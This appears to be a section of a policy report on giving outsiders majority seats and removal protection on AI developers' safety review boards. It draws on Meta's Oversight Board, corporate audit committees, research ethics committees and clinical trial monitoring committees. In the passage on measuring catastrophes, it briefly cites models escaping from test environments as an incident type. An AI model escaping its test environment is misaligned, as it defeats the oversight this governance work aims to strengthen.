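| Subject of the recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
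| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Meta had completed 24% of them. It was slowest on policy, with 34 of 43 still in progress. These numbers leave out everything Meta completed or rejected in earlier years, so they can't replace the 74%, but they suggest that "in progress" is a large category.

Some of the completed recommendations had effects that no single ruling could have had. Meta used to remove many posts that contained the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", near the name of someone on its list of dangerous people. The Oversight Board pointed out that the word has other meanings and is not always praise. After Meta changed the rule, the number of daily posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The board also pressed Meta to label images and videos made with AI, and in 29 days of October 2024 Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled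 items. The board's recommendations, which Meta is free to ignore, have probably changed more than its binding rulings.

In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), Evelyn Douek, a law scholar who has followed the Oversight Board closely, credits it with meaningful independence from Meta and with real reforms. She also stresses, in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, that it has power over the company "only insofar and for as long as Meta permits it to".

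### Decisions Meta made without the Oversight Board

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on community notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. It also loosened its rules on posts about subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta did not need the Oversight Board's consent for any of these changes, which were among the most important to its content policy in years. In April the board's members criticised Meta for changing its fact-checking "hastily", according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* (2025), and recommended that it study how well the new system worked.

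The Citizens' *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025) quotes Ben Wyskida calling on the board's members to "resign en masse" because Meta had sidelined them. Wyskida spoke for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, an independent group set up by people who worried that Meta's board would have too little power. Nine members of Axon's board had resigned together, but Meta's members stayed, and the company later asked for their advice on taking community notes to other countries.

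The Oversight Board advised caution in places with repressive governments, large disinformation networks or high-risk elections. In September 2026 Meta announced tests of community notes in 16 Latin American countries. The board's co-chairs replied that some of those countries had the problems the board had warned about. They gave Meta credit for testing the programme before expanding it, but they had not yet received the first report they had asked for, on the criteria Meta would use to judge each country's risks. They also objected to any plan to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking. By staying, the board's members had some influence over how Meta extended the policy, though they had no part in choosing it.

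In 2022 Meta also asked the Oversight Board for guidance on its handling of posts about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing the safety of its staff. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* pointed out that Russia had been threatening employees of technology platforms well before Meta made the request. Its writer thinks the board has improved Facebook, but the article recalls critics' old fear that the company would keep decisions for itself once the stakes were high enough.

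The members also depend on Meta for most of what they know. A whistleblower revealed cross-check, a programme that gives prominent users extra reviews before Meta removes their posts. The Oversight Board then examined it thoroughly and made 32 recommendations, and Meta admitted to "a lack of governance". In another case the members asked Meta to regularly publish the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rules on violence. Meta had not provided the data by the time of the five-year review, which concedes that the Oversight Board "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

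The 74% doesn't measure how often Meta's behaviour improved, because even a recommendation that the company has carried out may not solve the problem. In 2023 the members asked for a framework to measure Meta's work on elections, and Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had one. In October 2026 the co-chairs criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during the country's election campaign. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that they also asked why cross-check had not covered the accounts. Mistakes are inevitable at Meta's scale, and these two don't prove that the framework failed.

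The Oversight Board's remit has grown in some ways. In 2026 it reviewed Meta's banning of whole accounts for the first time, and *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that it raised "due process concerns". Over the same period, Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions slowed, according to the sources of Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Carozza has since announced, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, that Meta has extended the funding through 2028 and promised to keep referring difficult cases. Without referrals, the Board would still have users' appeals to judge, but it would hear less often about questions that Meta itself finds hard.

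### Where more outside seats would not have helped

All four bodies had an outside majority, assuming no member had disqualifying business ties to the company, so a shortage of outside seats did not cause their problems.

| Body | Outsiders | Power over the company | Access to information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | 8 of 8 | Advice | Closed before it could use any | Google closed it after nine days |
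| DeepMind Health's reviewers | 9 of 9 | Published criticism | Broad, with their own experts | Ended when the unit's team moved to Google |
| Axon's ethics board | Apparently all 12 | Advice on products | Good on the pilot, almost none on the school plan | Nine resigned |
| Meta's Oversight Board | All | Binding on posts, advice on policy | Mostly what Meta supplies | Still at work |

Google's council and DeepMind's panel ended because the company closed or reorganised them. A ninth outsider at Google or a tenth at DeepMind would not have prevented this. The panel is the more worrying case for anyone designing a review board, because it had done its job well and ended without anyone attacking it. The corporate group moved a team from one subsidiary to another, possibly for ordinary reasons, and the move ended the panel's oversight. An AI developer could do the same by moving a project to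 a new subsidiary.

At Axon and Meta, management made the largest decisions without asking their outside boards. Even a binding vote on Axon's pilot might not have stopped the school plan, since Smith could have argued that it was a different project. A review board for AI models would face the same problem if it approved a model for use by vetted biologists and the developer then offered it to everyone. To prevent this, the company would have to write into the board's remit that each new use needs a new decision. Outside members couldn't add that rule later by winning a vote.

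The outside seats did affect what members were willing to say. If Axon's employees had held seven of the 12 seats and had all favoured the pilot, the board would have recommended an armed drone, and Smith could have cited that vote when he announced the school plan. Because outsiders held every seat, the company had to act against the recorded advice of its own experts, and newspapers reported their resignations. DeepMind's reviewers could likewise publish an awkward question about Alphabet because none of them worked for it.

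It remains unclear how a technology company would treat a binding vote that cost it a lot of money. Meta accepted binding rulings on individual posts, where losing costs it little money, but kept control of its policies. The other three companies gave their outsiders no binding vote. The nearest test is Ben & Jerry's, where the owner bypassed the directors. Meta's good record of obeying its Oversight Board is therefore weak evidence that a developer would obey a review board that voted to delay a flagship model.

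## Evidence from company boards and research ethics committees

Other institutions have given outsiders real votes for much longer than technology companies have. Independent directors have held most board seats at large American companies for decades, and outsiders have long sat on the committees that approve medical research on people. Researchers have studied both, but the research on company boards has mostly measured profit, whereas a safety review board would exist to prevent rare disasters.

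### The rules for listed companies

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts from investors, although 11 of its 14 directors were independent. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be an independent director. This committee oversees the company's accounts and its outside auditor. On November 4, 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq under which most listed companies now need an independent majority on the whole board (FindLaw, *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence*).

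Under current NYSE rules, a director does not count as independent if he or she worked for the company in the past three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any 12 months of that period, apart from directors' fees. The same applies to a director who works for a firm whose yearly business with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is larger. If a director passes these and a few similar tests, the company's own board decides whether he or she has a "material relationship" with the company. Owning a lot of shares does not in itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

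Ingrid Solheim, the fictional microbiologist whose laboratory gets $400,000 of computing a year from the developer, would not automatically fail the exchange's independence test, because the amount is below $1 million. The other directors could then decide that it did not matter. The exchange does not count donations to charities as business payments, though a company must disclose large donations to a charity that one of its independent directors runs. An AI developer that copied these rules would miss research grants and donated computing, which are probably the most common ties between developers and the people qualified to judge them.

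Under the rules, a company in which one shareholder or group controls more than half of the votes for directors may skip the independent majority, but it still needs a fully independent audit committee. The committee must have at least three members, including one with financial expertise. A developer could usefully copy this requirement for safety, with a small committee of outsiders that even a controlling founder had to accept.

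### Profit

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) was the first large study of whether American companies with more independent boards do better over many years. Bhagat and Black found no evidence that these companies do better, and some hints that they do worse. But struggling companies tended to add independent directors, so a simple comparison can make independence look harmful when the poor results came first.

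The new rules offered a way round this problem, because they forced some companies to add outsiders while others already had enough. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference as a natural experiment. Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened it at companies where information was hard to get. The paper measured this difficulty partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how well they predicted its earnings.

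A frontier AI developer surely belongs in the second group, because the most important facts about its models are in unpublished test results that go out of date within months. This is a warning for supporters of an outside majority, but the study measured financial performance, and a review board that delays a dangerous model may hurt profits by doing its job. The study's explanation, that outsiders who don't understand a company make poor decisions about it, still applies to review boards.

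Some companies met the new rules without replacing any directors. The legal definition allowed them to reclassify existing directors as independent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), even though those directors kept the same friendships. An AI developer could do this too, for instance by letting an adviser's consulting contract lapse a week before announcing the new board.

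### Fraud and false accounts

Audit committees are a closer comparison than whole boards, because their job is to catch problems. In a 1996 article in The Accounting Review, Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. The companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors on their boards, but having an audit committee made no significant difference.

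Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha got a less encouraging result in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005). They matched 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings with 159 that did not. Neither the independence of the board nor that of the audit committee was related to whether a company had to make a correction. But corrections were less likely at companies whose board or audit committee included an independent director with a background in finance or accounting.

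Neither study proves cause and effect, since a company that chooses a financial expert may be careful in other ways. Still, the second result is plausible and directly relevant to choosing outside members. A retired diplomat and a biosecurity researcher could both count as outside members, but only the researcher would be likely to notice that a test of a model's biological knowledge had left out the hardest step.

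Misconduct continued after the reforms. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) reported that Avci, Schipani and Seyhun found no decline in the number or size of class-action settlements after Sarbanes-Oxley. In their analysis, both executives and outside directors were still manipulating the dates of stock option grants to make the options more valuable. Settlements are a crude measure of misconduct, because they also depend on how eagerly lawyers sue and how far share prices fall. The finding about options is more damaging to the case for outside directors, because it shows that the people meant to monitor executives took part in the misconduct.

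Nobody will be able to run studies like these on AI catastrophes. Suppose that five developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every year, and that outside majorities would halve that risk. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from 61% to 78%. There would probably be no catastrophe either way, so researchers could learn little from the decade about whether the boards had helped. They would learn more by counting smaller incidents, such as models escaping from test environments, and by checking how often a board had asked for a safeguard that later proved necessary.

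### Friends of the chief executive

A director is formally independent if they have no disqualifying job, payment or family tie, but they may still be an old friend of the chief executive. Social independence also requires having no personal connections that would make it awkward to oppose someone.

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at large American companies, such as a shared university, military service or home region. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were also socially independent.

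Boards that also passed the stricter test paid their chief executives significantly less than boards that passed only the formal one, and their chief executives' pay and jobs depended more on the company's performance. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of outsiders matters as well as their number. But it comes from comparing different companies, and a chief executive who is powerful for other reasons might get both friendly directors and high pay.

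Companies can also respond to an independence rule by choosing outsiders who are friendly to management. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies replaced insiders with outside directors who had ties to the chief executive. A developer's chief executive who chose all four outside members of a review board could likewise pick people with such ties without breaking any rule.

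Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when the rules made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to the other top executives, partly by appointing people they already knew. This did not happen at companies where the chief executive's social ties to the independent directors increased, which suggests that a friendly board and a friendly management team can substitute for each other. At an AI developer, an executive who lost control of the review board would have more reason to put loyal people in charge of the evaluation team, whose findings the board reads.

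Charitable donations can also tie a director to a company. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* examined companies that gave money to charities connected with their own independent directors. Chief executives were overpaid more when those directors helped set their pay. A director may gain nothing personally from such a donation but still not want the charity to lose it. A developer that funds a safety institute and appoints the institute's head to its review board would create a similar problem, even if it barred board members from owning its shares and paid them only a modest fee.

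Excluding everyone with a social tie would be impractical, because many people who study dangerous AI models have worked together. A developer could instead let other institutions nominate members, ask candidates to list their ties to its executives, and limit how many members share an employer, a funder or a former laboratory.

Even ordinary companies are limited by the supply of qualified outsiders. Linck, Netter and Yang, in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied 8,000 public companies and found that the reforms raised demand for outside directors while the extra work and legal risk made people less willing to serve. *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* (2015), from a US Treasury research office, found that the companies most affected also had more interlocking directorships, in which one person sits on the boards of two companies.

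AI developers would need far fewer outside members than listed companies do. Five developers with four outside seats each would need 20 people, while the stock exchange rules apply to thousands of companies. But those 20 would need rarer skills, and a developer would be very unlikely to show its unreleased models to someone who also sat on a competitor's review board.

### Lone outsiders on ethics committees

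An American research ethics committee, officially called an institutional review board, resembles a binding review board more closely than a company's directors do. It reviews one proposed study at a time and can approve it, require changes or reject it. The hospital or university cannot overrule a rejection. But outsiders seldom have a majority. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, quotes the federal rules, which require at least one member with no other tie to the institution and at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. One person can fill both roles, so on a committee of ten, nine members could work for the institution.

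According to the National Academies, two national advisory bodies recommended increasing the share of members of the public on each research ethics committee to at least 25%, still far short of a majority.

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres to see what the unaffiliated members did. Committees usually assign each proposal to a few members for close study, and the unaffiliated members were rarely the lead reviewer. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. They were much more active in discussing proposals assigned to someone else, and their comments were mostly about what the consent form told patients.

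In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey of ethics committee members at the US National Institutes of Health, nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists who replied thought their primary duty was to review the consent form. Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) examined 38 studies from around the world in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* and found repeated reports of scientists and doctors dominating the discussion. Members without scientific training relied heavily on them for everything except the consent form.

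Outsiders can find this uncomfortable even when they are well educated. Klitzman summarises a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 unaffiliated and nonscientific members, of whom 72% had advanced degrees. They had served for more than eight years on average, yet 88% had sometimes felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more training. Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* reported that the same people were nonetheless committed to the work and generally positive about it.

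These studies give good reason to doubt that one or two outsiders would change much on a review board of employees. They are weaker evidence that an outside majority of experts would change little. Most of the outsiders studied were both outnumbered and untrained in the subject, and it is hard to tell which kept them quiet. Solheim would not be shy about discussing laboratory work or need the developer's staff to explain it, though she might defer to them on cybersecurity.

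Tumilty and colleagues describe a comparison in which nonscientists on ethics committees tended to see themselves as lacking expertise, while members of separate community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. The difference suggests that a member's role affects whether they see themselves as an expert. A developer could apply this by giving each outside member a subject to lead on, such as biology or the security of model weights, and having that person speak first when the board discusses it.

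The University of Utah has gone further with its Panel C, which has ten members, only two of them scientists. *University of Utah IRB*, published by AAHRPP, an organisation that accredits research oversight programmes, reports that the panel's review of a risky operation on healthy volunteers led researchers to change how they explained the study to participants. The panel has also had more consent forms translated into Spanish. These changes are useful, but they concern the same documents that lone outsiders already concentrate on, and nobody has compared the panel's decisions with those of an ordinary committee on the same proposals. The University of Utah (2024) roster also lists some of the nonscientists as university employees, so a panel with a community majority may not have an outside majority.

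Employees on ethics committees face pressures that help explain why outsiders are there. In *Members of the Same Club*, another of Klitzman's interview studies, a committee member described a junior doctor who reviewed his own teachers' proposals and told them what he thought was wrong. The committee had warned him that his department might not like it and had told him he could step aside. He carried on, but other junior members might not. *From anonymity to "open doors"* reports that many committees keep reviewers' names secret to avoid friction with the researchers they judge. Secrecy would be harder on a seven-member review board, where the chief executive could easily guess which employee had objected.

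A developer could check whether its board listens to the outside members. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* suggests reviewing minutes or recordings for members whose views are regularly missing, and surveying members about whether others listen to them. The developer could also count how often an outside member's question led to another test, which would be a better measure than attendance.

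### Committees that can recommend stopping a trial

Clinical trials offer a more encouraging example. While a trial runs, a data monitoring committee reviews the results so far and advises the sponsor, usually the drug company or public body responsible for the trial, whether to continue, change or stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires such a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness.

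The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that would replace guidance from 2006, describes how these committees should work. The sponsor generally appoints the members, sometimes with the trial's steering committee, and pays them for their time. Members should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor, none with its direct competitors, and no other part in running the trial. Experiments on who pays the reviewer suggest that a fee can also affect judgement, but the committee has an unusual advantage that may partly offset this effect.

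In many trials, neither the patients nor the sponsor knows who is getting the new drug and who the comparison treatment, but the monitoring committee is allowed to compare the two groups. A statistician independent of the sponsor should prepare the figures, and the committee members discuss them in a closed session. So these outsiders know more than the company about the question they have to answer. But at an AI developer, management sees the results first and controls the staff who write them up.

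Data monitoring committees are often right to say nothing. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* reviewed 586 trials whose results were examined before the trials ended. The reports of some of these trials did not mention a committee.

| What happened to the trial | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued to its planned end or beyond | 457 | 78% |
| Stopped early because the treatment worked | 53 | 9% |
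| Stopped because success had become unlikely | 28 | 5% |
| Stopped early because of harm | 22 | 4% |
| Stopped early for other reasons | 26 | 4% |

A review board with a similar record would approve most models, and the few it stopped would justify its existence. Blocking few models would not in itself show that the board was weak. One committee member interviewed in *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* said that "nine out of ten trials are straightforward" and that the tenth was difficult.

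It is hard to show how many of these trials would have stopped without outsiders. Machado, Mainoli and colleagues (2023), in *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined the records of 13,928 trials on children. Among trials that ended early, 15.7% of those with a monitoring committee stopped because of their scientific results, compared with 7.3% of those without one. That is roughly 49 of all 5,529 trials with a committee and 24 of all 6,827 without one. But sponsors are more likely to appoint committees for dangerous trials, which have more reasons to stop, so the committees may explain only part of the difference.

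*Trials in adult critical care that show increased mortality* looked at ten trials in which the new treatment raised the death rate. Eight stopped early because of possible harm, and all but two of the ten had an independent committee with stopping rules written in advance. One of the two trials without such a committee also stopped early, after checks of its results every 50 patients. Regular checks may therefore matter as much as who makes them.

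Unlike a binding review board, a monitoring committee can only advise. The National Law Review notes that the sponsor makes the final decision to end a trial. But a sponsor has strong reasons to listen, because it must investigate safety warnings, may have to report them to the FDA, and needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. An AI developer usually faces no regulator that can withhold approval in this way, so advice alone would probably achieve less.

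The biggest scientific difference is that drug trials have a comparison group. If 30 patients die on the new drug and 15 on the old one, the committee can weigh that difference when deciding whether to stop the trial. A review board would have no such count for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, and by the time it did, stopping the model would be too late. The board would have to rely on warning signs such as test scores and failed safeguards.

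A developer and its board could still agree in advance on which results should stop a release. The FDA usually expects less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it because a drug works, and a developer could likewise require less evidence to delay a release than to go ahead with it. Writing these criteria down early would make it harder for either side to change them once a launch date was close.

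The FDA also advises against appointing people known to have strong views on the treatment being tested. Applied loosely to AI, that advice might exclude Paul Christiano, who has published his estimate of the risk that humans lose control of AI. That would be a mistake, because almost everyone who understands the subject has a view about AI in general. A narrower rule could exclude people who have already taken a public position on whether a particular model should be released.

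The FDA recognises that a strict definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, since they have often worked with the people running the trial. It therefore lets the sponsor's staff explain the trial in an open session and then leave before the committee compares the results. Similarly, on a review board with four outside members and three employees, the employees could explain the tests and answer questions, then the outsiders could discuss the results alone before all seven voted.

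*A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* found that many reports on children's clinical trials that ended early did not mention a monitoring committee or its part in the decision. Readers could not tell whether independent members had recommended stopping or the sponsor had decided alone. Because OpenAI is silent about its Safety and Security Committee, outsiders similarly cannot tell whether the committee influenced a decision or the company made it alone.

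## How members can be removed and what protects them

An outside majority gives little protection if the company can undo it after the first vote it dislikes. Dismissing a member soon after a vote would look bad, so a company is more likely to choose a less visible method. The table lists the main methods and the rules that guard against them.

| Route | How it might happen | Protection | What can still go wrong |
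|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The company ends a member's appointment early | Listed causes, a special majority and written reasons | The company finds a trivial offence that fits the list |
| Non-renewal | The company lets a one-year term run out | One long term, with existing members choosing the successor | Members choose people like themselves |
| Added seats | The company appoints two more employees | A fixed number of seats | Seats stay empty |
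| Rewritten charter | The company narrows the board's remit or changes who may serve | An amendment lock | The lock also preserves mistakes |
| Abolition | The company closes the board | An amendment lock | A reorganisation moves the work elsewhere |
| Pressure to resign | Staff, investors or executives make the job unbearable | Written reasons for each vote, and successors chosen by the remaining outsiders | Everyone leaves at once |

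A special majority requires more votes than a bare majority. Suppose a board has four outsiders and three employees, and dismissing a member takes five votes. To remove an outsider, the employees must then persuade two of the other outsiders, whereas with a bare majority they would need only one. Written reasons for a dismissal stop the company from later offering an arbitrator a better explanation than the one it gave at the time.

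A single long term protects members from the subtler pressure of seeking renewal. Ingrid Solheim, the fictional microbiologist, holds a one-year appointment that the chief executive can renew, so she has a reason to keep the chief executive happy. A single six-year term would remove that reason. If the four outside terms started at even intervals, a seat would fall vacant every 18 months, and nobody could replace all four outsiders at once. The drawback is that a lazy or mistaken member could stay for six years, which is a very long time in AI.

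An amendment lock requires somebody outside management, such as the outside members, a trust or a public official, to agree before the company changes the board's rules. Without a lock, an owner can write a new limit on who may serve, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's. But locks can also protect a bad design. If changes to OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee had required its members' consent, Altman and the five other employees on it could have refused to give up their seats in 2024.

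### Losing the majority without a dismissal

Suppose Solheim's research agreement has lapsed, so she now counts as one of four outside members on a board of seven. In April she and the other three outsiders block a flagship model. When her term ends in June, the chief executive gives her seat to a vice president, which leaves three outsiders and four employees. Alternatively, the company keeps all four outsiders and adds seats for its heads of product and security, so outsiders hold four of nine seats. Either change ends the outside majority without the company dismissing anyone over a vote.

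In the earlier voting example, the original board blocks a dangerous model 47% of the time. Replacing one outsider with an employee cuts this to 29%. Adding two employees has the same effect, because a block then takes five votes. If the employees never vote to block, either change cuts the chance from 24% to zero.

The charter could protect against added seats by fixing the number of votes that block a release at four, however large the board becomes. Adding two employees would then raise the chance of a block to 59%, since each newcomer might occasionally agree with the outsiders. Even if the newcomers never did, the four outsiders could still block a release alone. This rule doesn't help against non-renewal, because three outsiders would need an employee's vote.

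The company could also replace Solheim with an old friend of the chief executive who meets the definition of an outside member. The board would still formally have an outside majority, so the public would have little reason to notice. The rule on who chooses her successor therefore matters as much as the length of her term.

### Vote protection and false reasons

Vote protection, the rule that no member loses a seat over the substance of a decision or vote, directly addresses the risk of retaliation by the company. Schuett and colleagues recommend it, and would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's charter or code of conduct. Similarly, the charter of Meta's Oversight Board lets its trustees remove members before the end of their terms for violating the code of conduct, but not for their decisions about content.

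Read literally, the clause is narrow. It would protect a member who criticised Meta in a newspaper interview only if the trustees interpreted "decisions about content" broadly. It also covers only removal during a term, so it doesn't protect members from being denied another one. Members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three. The Oversight Board's own membership committee recommends whom to renew, which makes it harder for Meta to retaliate quietly against a member.

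A company can also find a pretext. Suppose that two months after Solheim's vote, the company discovers that she once named an unreleased product in an email to her department, which the code of conduct forbids. Two of the employees on the board have done the same, and nobody minded. The company could dismiss her over the email and still truthfully say that it has never punished a member for voting.

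Two departures from Google show how hard such cases are to judge. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Schuett and colleagues call the two cases highly problematic. Both researchers were employees, not review board members, but a company could give the same explanations for losing a board member.

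A member's protection depends much on who has the burden of proof. If Solheim had to prove that the company's real motive was her vote, she would probably lose, because the evidence would be in executives' heads and private messages. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already sets a better rule for employees of listed companies who report fraud. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the employee does not also have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

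A review board's charter could copy this by presuming that any dismissal within a year of a vote to block a model was a response to the vote, unless the company proved otherwise. In Solheim's case, the company would have to explain why it had ignored two identical emails from employees.

This protection does little if the chief executive judges whether the company has met its burden. The other outside members would be more independent, although they might protect a friend. An arbitrator both sides accepted in advance seems the best choice. Solheim should also keep her seat until the arbitrator rules. Otherwise, the company could keep her out of the one vote it cared about, even if it lost the case six months later.

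Real leaks make this approach difficult. If a member has sent a model's test results to a competitor, the company can't let her keep reading such results during a long inquiry. It could suspend her access at once and let an alternate, whom the other outside members had already chosen, vote in her place. Outside members would keep their majority during the inquiry, so the company would have less to gain by starting one on weak evidence.

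### Protections from government agencies

Governments have long tried to protect officials whose decisions may displease the people who appointed them. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Nicholas Caputo (2024) proposes that AI developers copy the rules for bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. This makes it hard for a president who wants lower interest rates before an election to install governors who will provide them. The Federal Reserve also covers its expenses with interest from government securities, so Congress does not set its budget each year.

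Caputo would give similar protection to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models, and its Safety Advisory Group. He points out that the chief executive controls who sits on the group, while the directors rely on the team and the group for the information they need to check the chief executive. If the team reports a danger and the group disagrees, the group can recommend doing nothing. One-year terms also leave the group little time to gain experience.

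Caputo proposes limiting the company's power to remove members and requiring the board of directors to ratify appointments, not just be consulted on them. The company would also set aside money for the work, and this funding would not depend on the company's growth. The protected staff would report to the directors. Caputo thinks a safety committee of directors, such as OpenAI's, is ineffective without protected staff at lower levels of the company.

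Everyone Caputo wants to protect works for the company, so his proposal is partly an alternative to an outside majority. The voting example suggests it could be a good one. Suppose protection raised the probability that an employee votes to block a dangerous model from 0.2 to 0.5. A board with two outsiders and five protected employees would then block it 62.5% of the time, compared with 47% for a board with four outsiders and three unprotected employees. A board with four outsiders and three protected employees would block it 74% of the time.

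The 0.5 is a guess, and probably optimistic. A rule against dismissal doesn't stop a manager from passing someone over for promotion, and a protected employee may still own shares and like the colleagues who built the model. Still, the comparison gives a developer a reason to protect the employees on its board, whether it rejects an outside majority or accepts one and leaves three seats to staff.

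Caputo accepts that protected safety teams would slow a company down and use money that could go towards useful products. He also thinks outside regulation would still be necessary and would serve the public better than anything companies do internally.

### What the courts have done to those agencies

American courts have been weakening the model that Caputo wants to copy. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the president from dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Caputo sees a trend against independent agencies since at least that decision.

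President Trump tested the 1935 rule in March 2025 by firing Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing any of the listed causes. Lower courts ordered the government to let her return. In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the president to keep her out of office while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

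The Supreme Court also took up the question of whether judges can reinstate a dismissed official. Humphrey had died before the 1935 ruling, and his estate was suing only for unpaid salary. The difference between money and reinstatement is crucial for a review board, because if Solheim can recover only the rest of her fee, a company with a billion-dollar launch at stake can afford to dismiss her illegally.

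Listing the causes for removal doesn't prevent disputes. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, for cause, citing allegations of false statements in mortgage applications. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued, and her lawyers called the allegations a pretext. The courts let her stay in office while they considered the case, so she could keep voting on interest rates.

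The Supreme Court's doctrine on removing agency officials does not bind private companies, because it rests on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. A chief executive has no such constitutional power, so a developer can promise not to dismiss a review board member without cause, and the member can sue if it breaks the promise. The main democratic argument against independent agencies, that voters elected the president but not the commissioners, doesn't apply either, because nobody elected the head of an AI developer. Caputo adds that the executive branch is at least meant to serve the public, whereas a developer's interest in profit can conflict with the public good.

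### When stockholders can remove directors

Company law matters more than constitutional law if the protected members sit on the board of directors. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(k) of the state's General Corporation Law, stockholders with a majority of the votes for directors can normally remove any director, with or without cause.

The law makes three exceptions. First, if directors serve staggered terms, so that only some of them face election each year, stockholders can remove them only for cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Second, if the company uses cumulative voting, which lets stockholders give all their votes to one candidate, a minority large enough to elect a director can usually prevent that director's removal without cause. Third, if one class of shares elects particular directors, only the holders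 of that class can remove those directors without cause.

A developer can't freely add exceptions. In the *VAALCO Energy* litigation (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down provisions that allowed removal only for cause at a company that had neither staggered terms nor cumulative voting. In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), the same court rejected a bylaw that required two-thirds of the voting power to remove a director. Limiting removal to listed causes or requiring a special majority may therefore not protect ordinary directors.

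Even a removal for cause has to follow a fair procedure. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the Court of Chancery held that directors must receive specific charges and a chance to answer them. The court decided that trying to take control of the company was not sufficient cause, but that a planned scheme to harass its officers would be. A developer might describe an outside member's repeated demands for test records as harassment, so its rules should state that asking for information relevant to a vote is part of a member's job.

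A developer that wants to protect safety directors from removal could stagger their terms, or let a trust hold a class of shares that elects them. If it puts the outsiders on a separate review board instead, section 141(k) does not apply to them, and the developer can set the removal rules by contract.

### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman had about as much legal protection from removal as directors can have. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and it had no stockholders who could vote the directors out. The directors elected their own successors, and Microsoft and the other investors in the commercial arm had no votes on the nonprofit's board.

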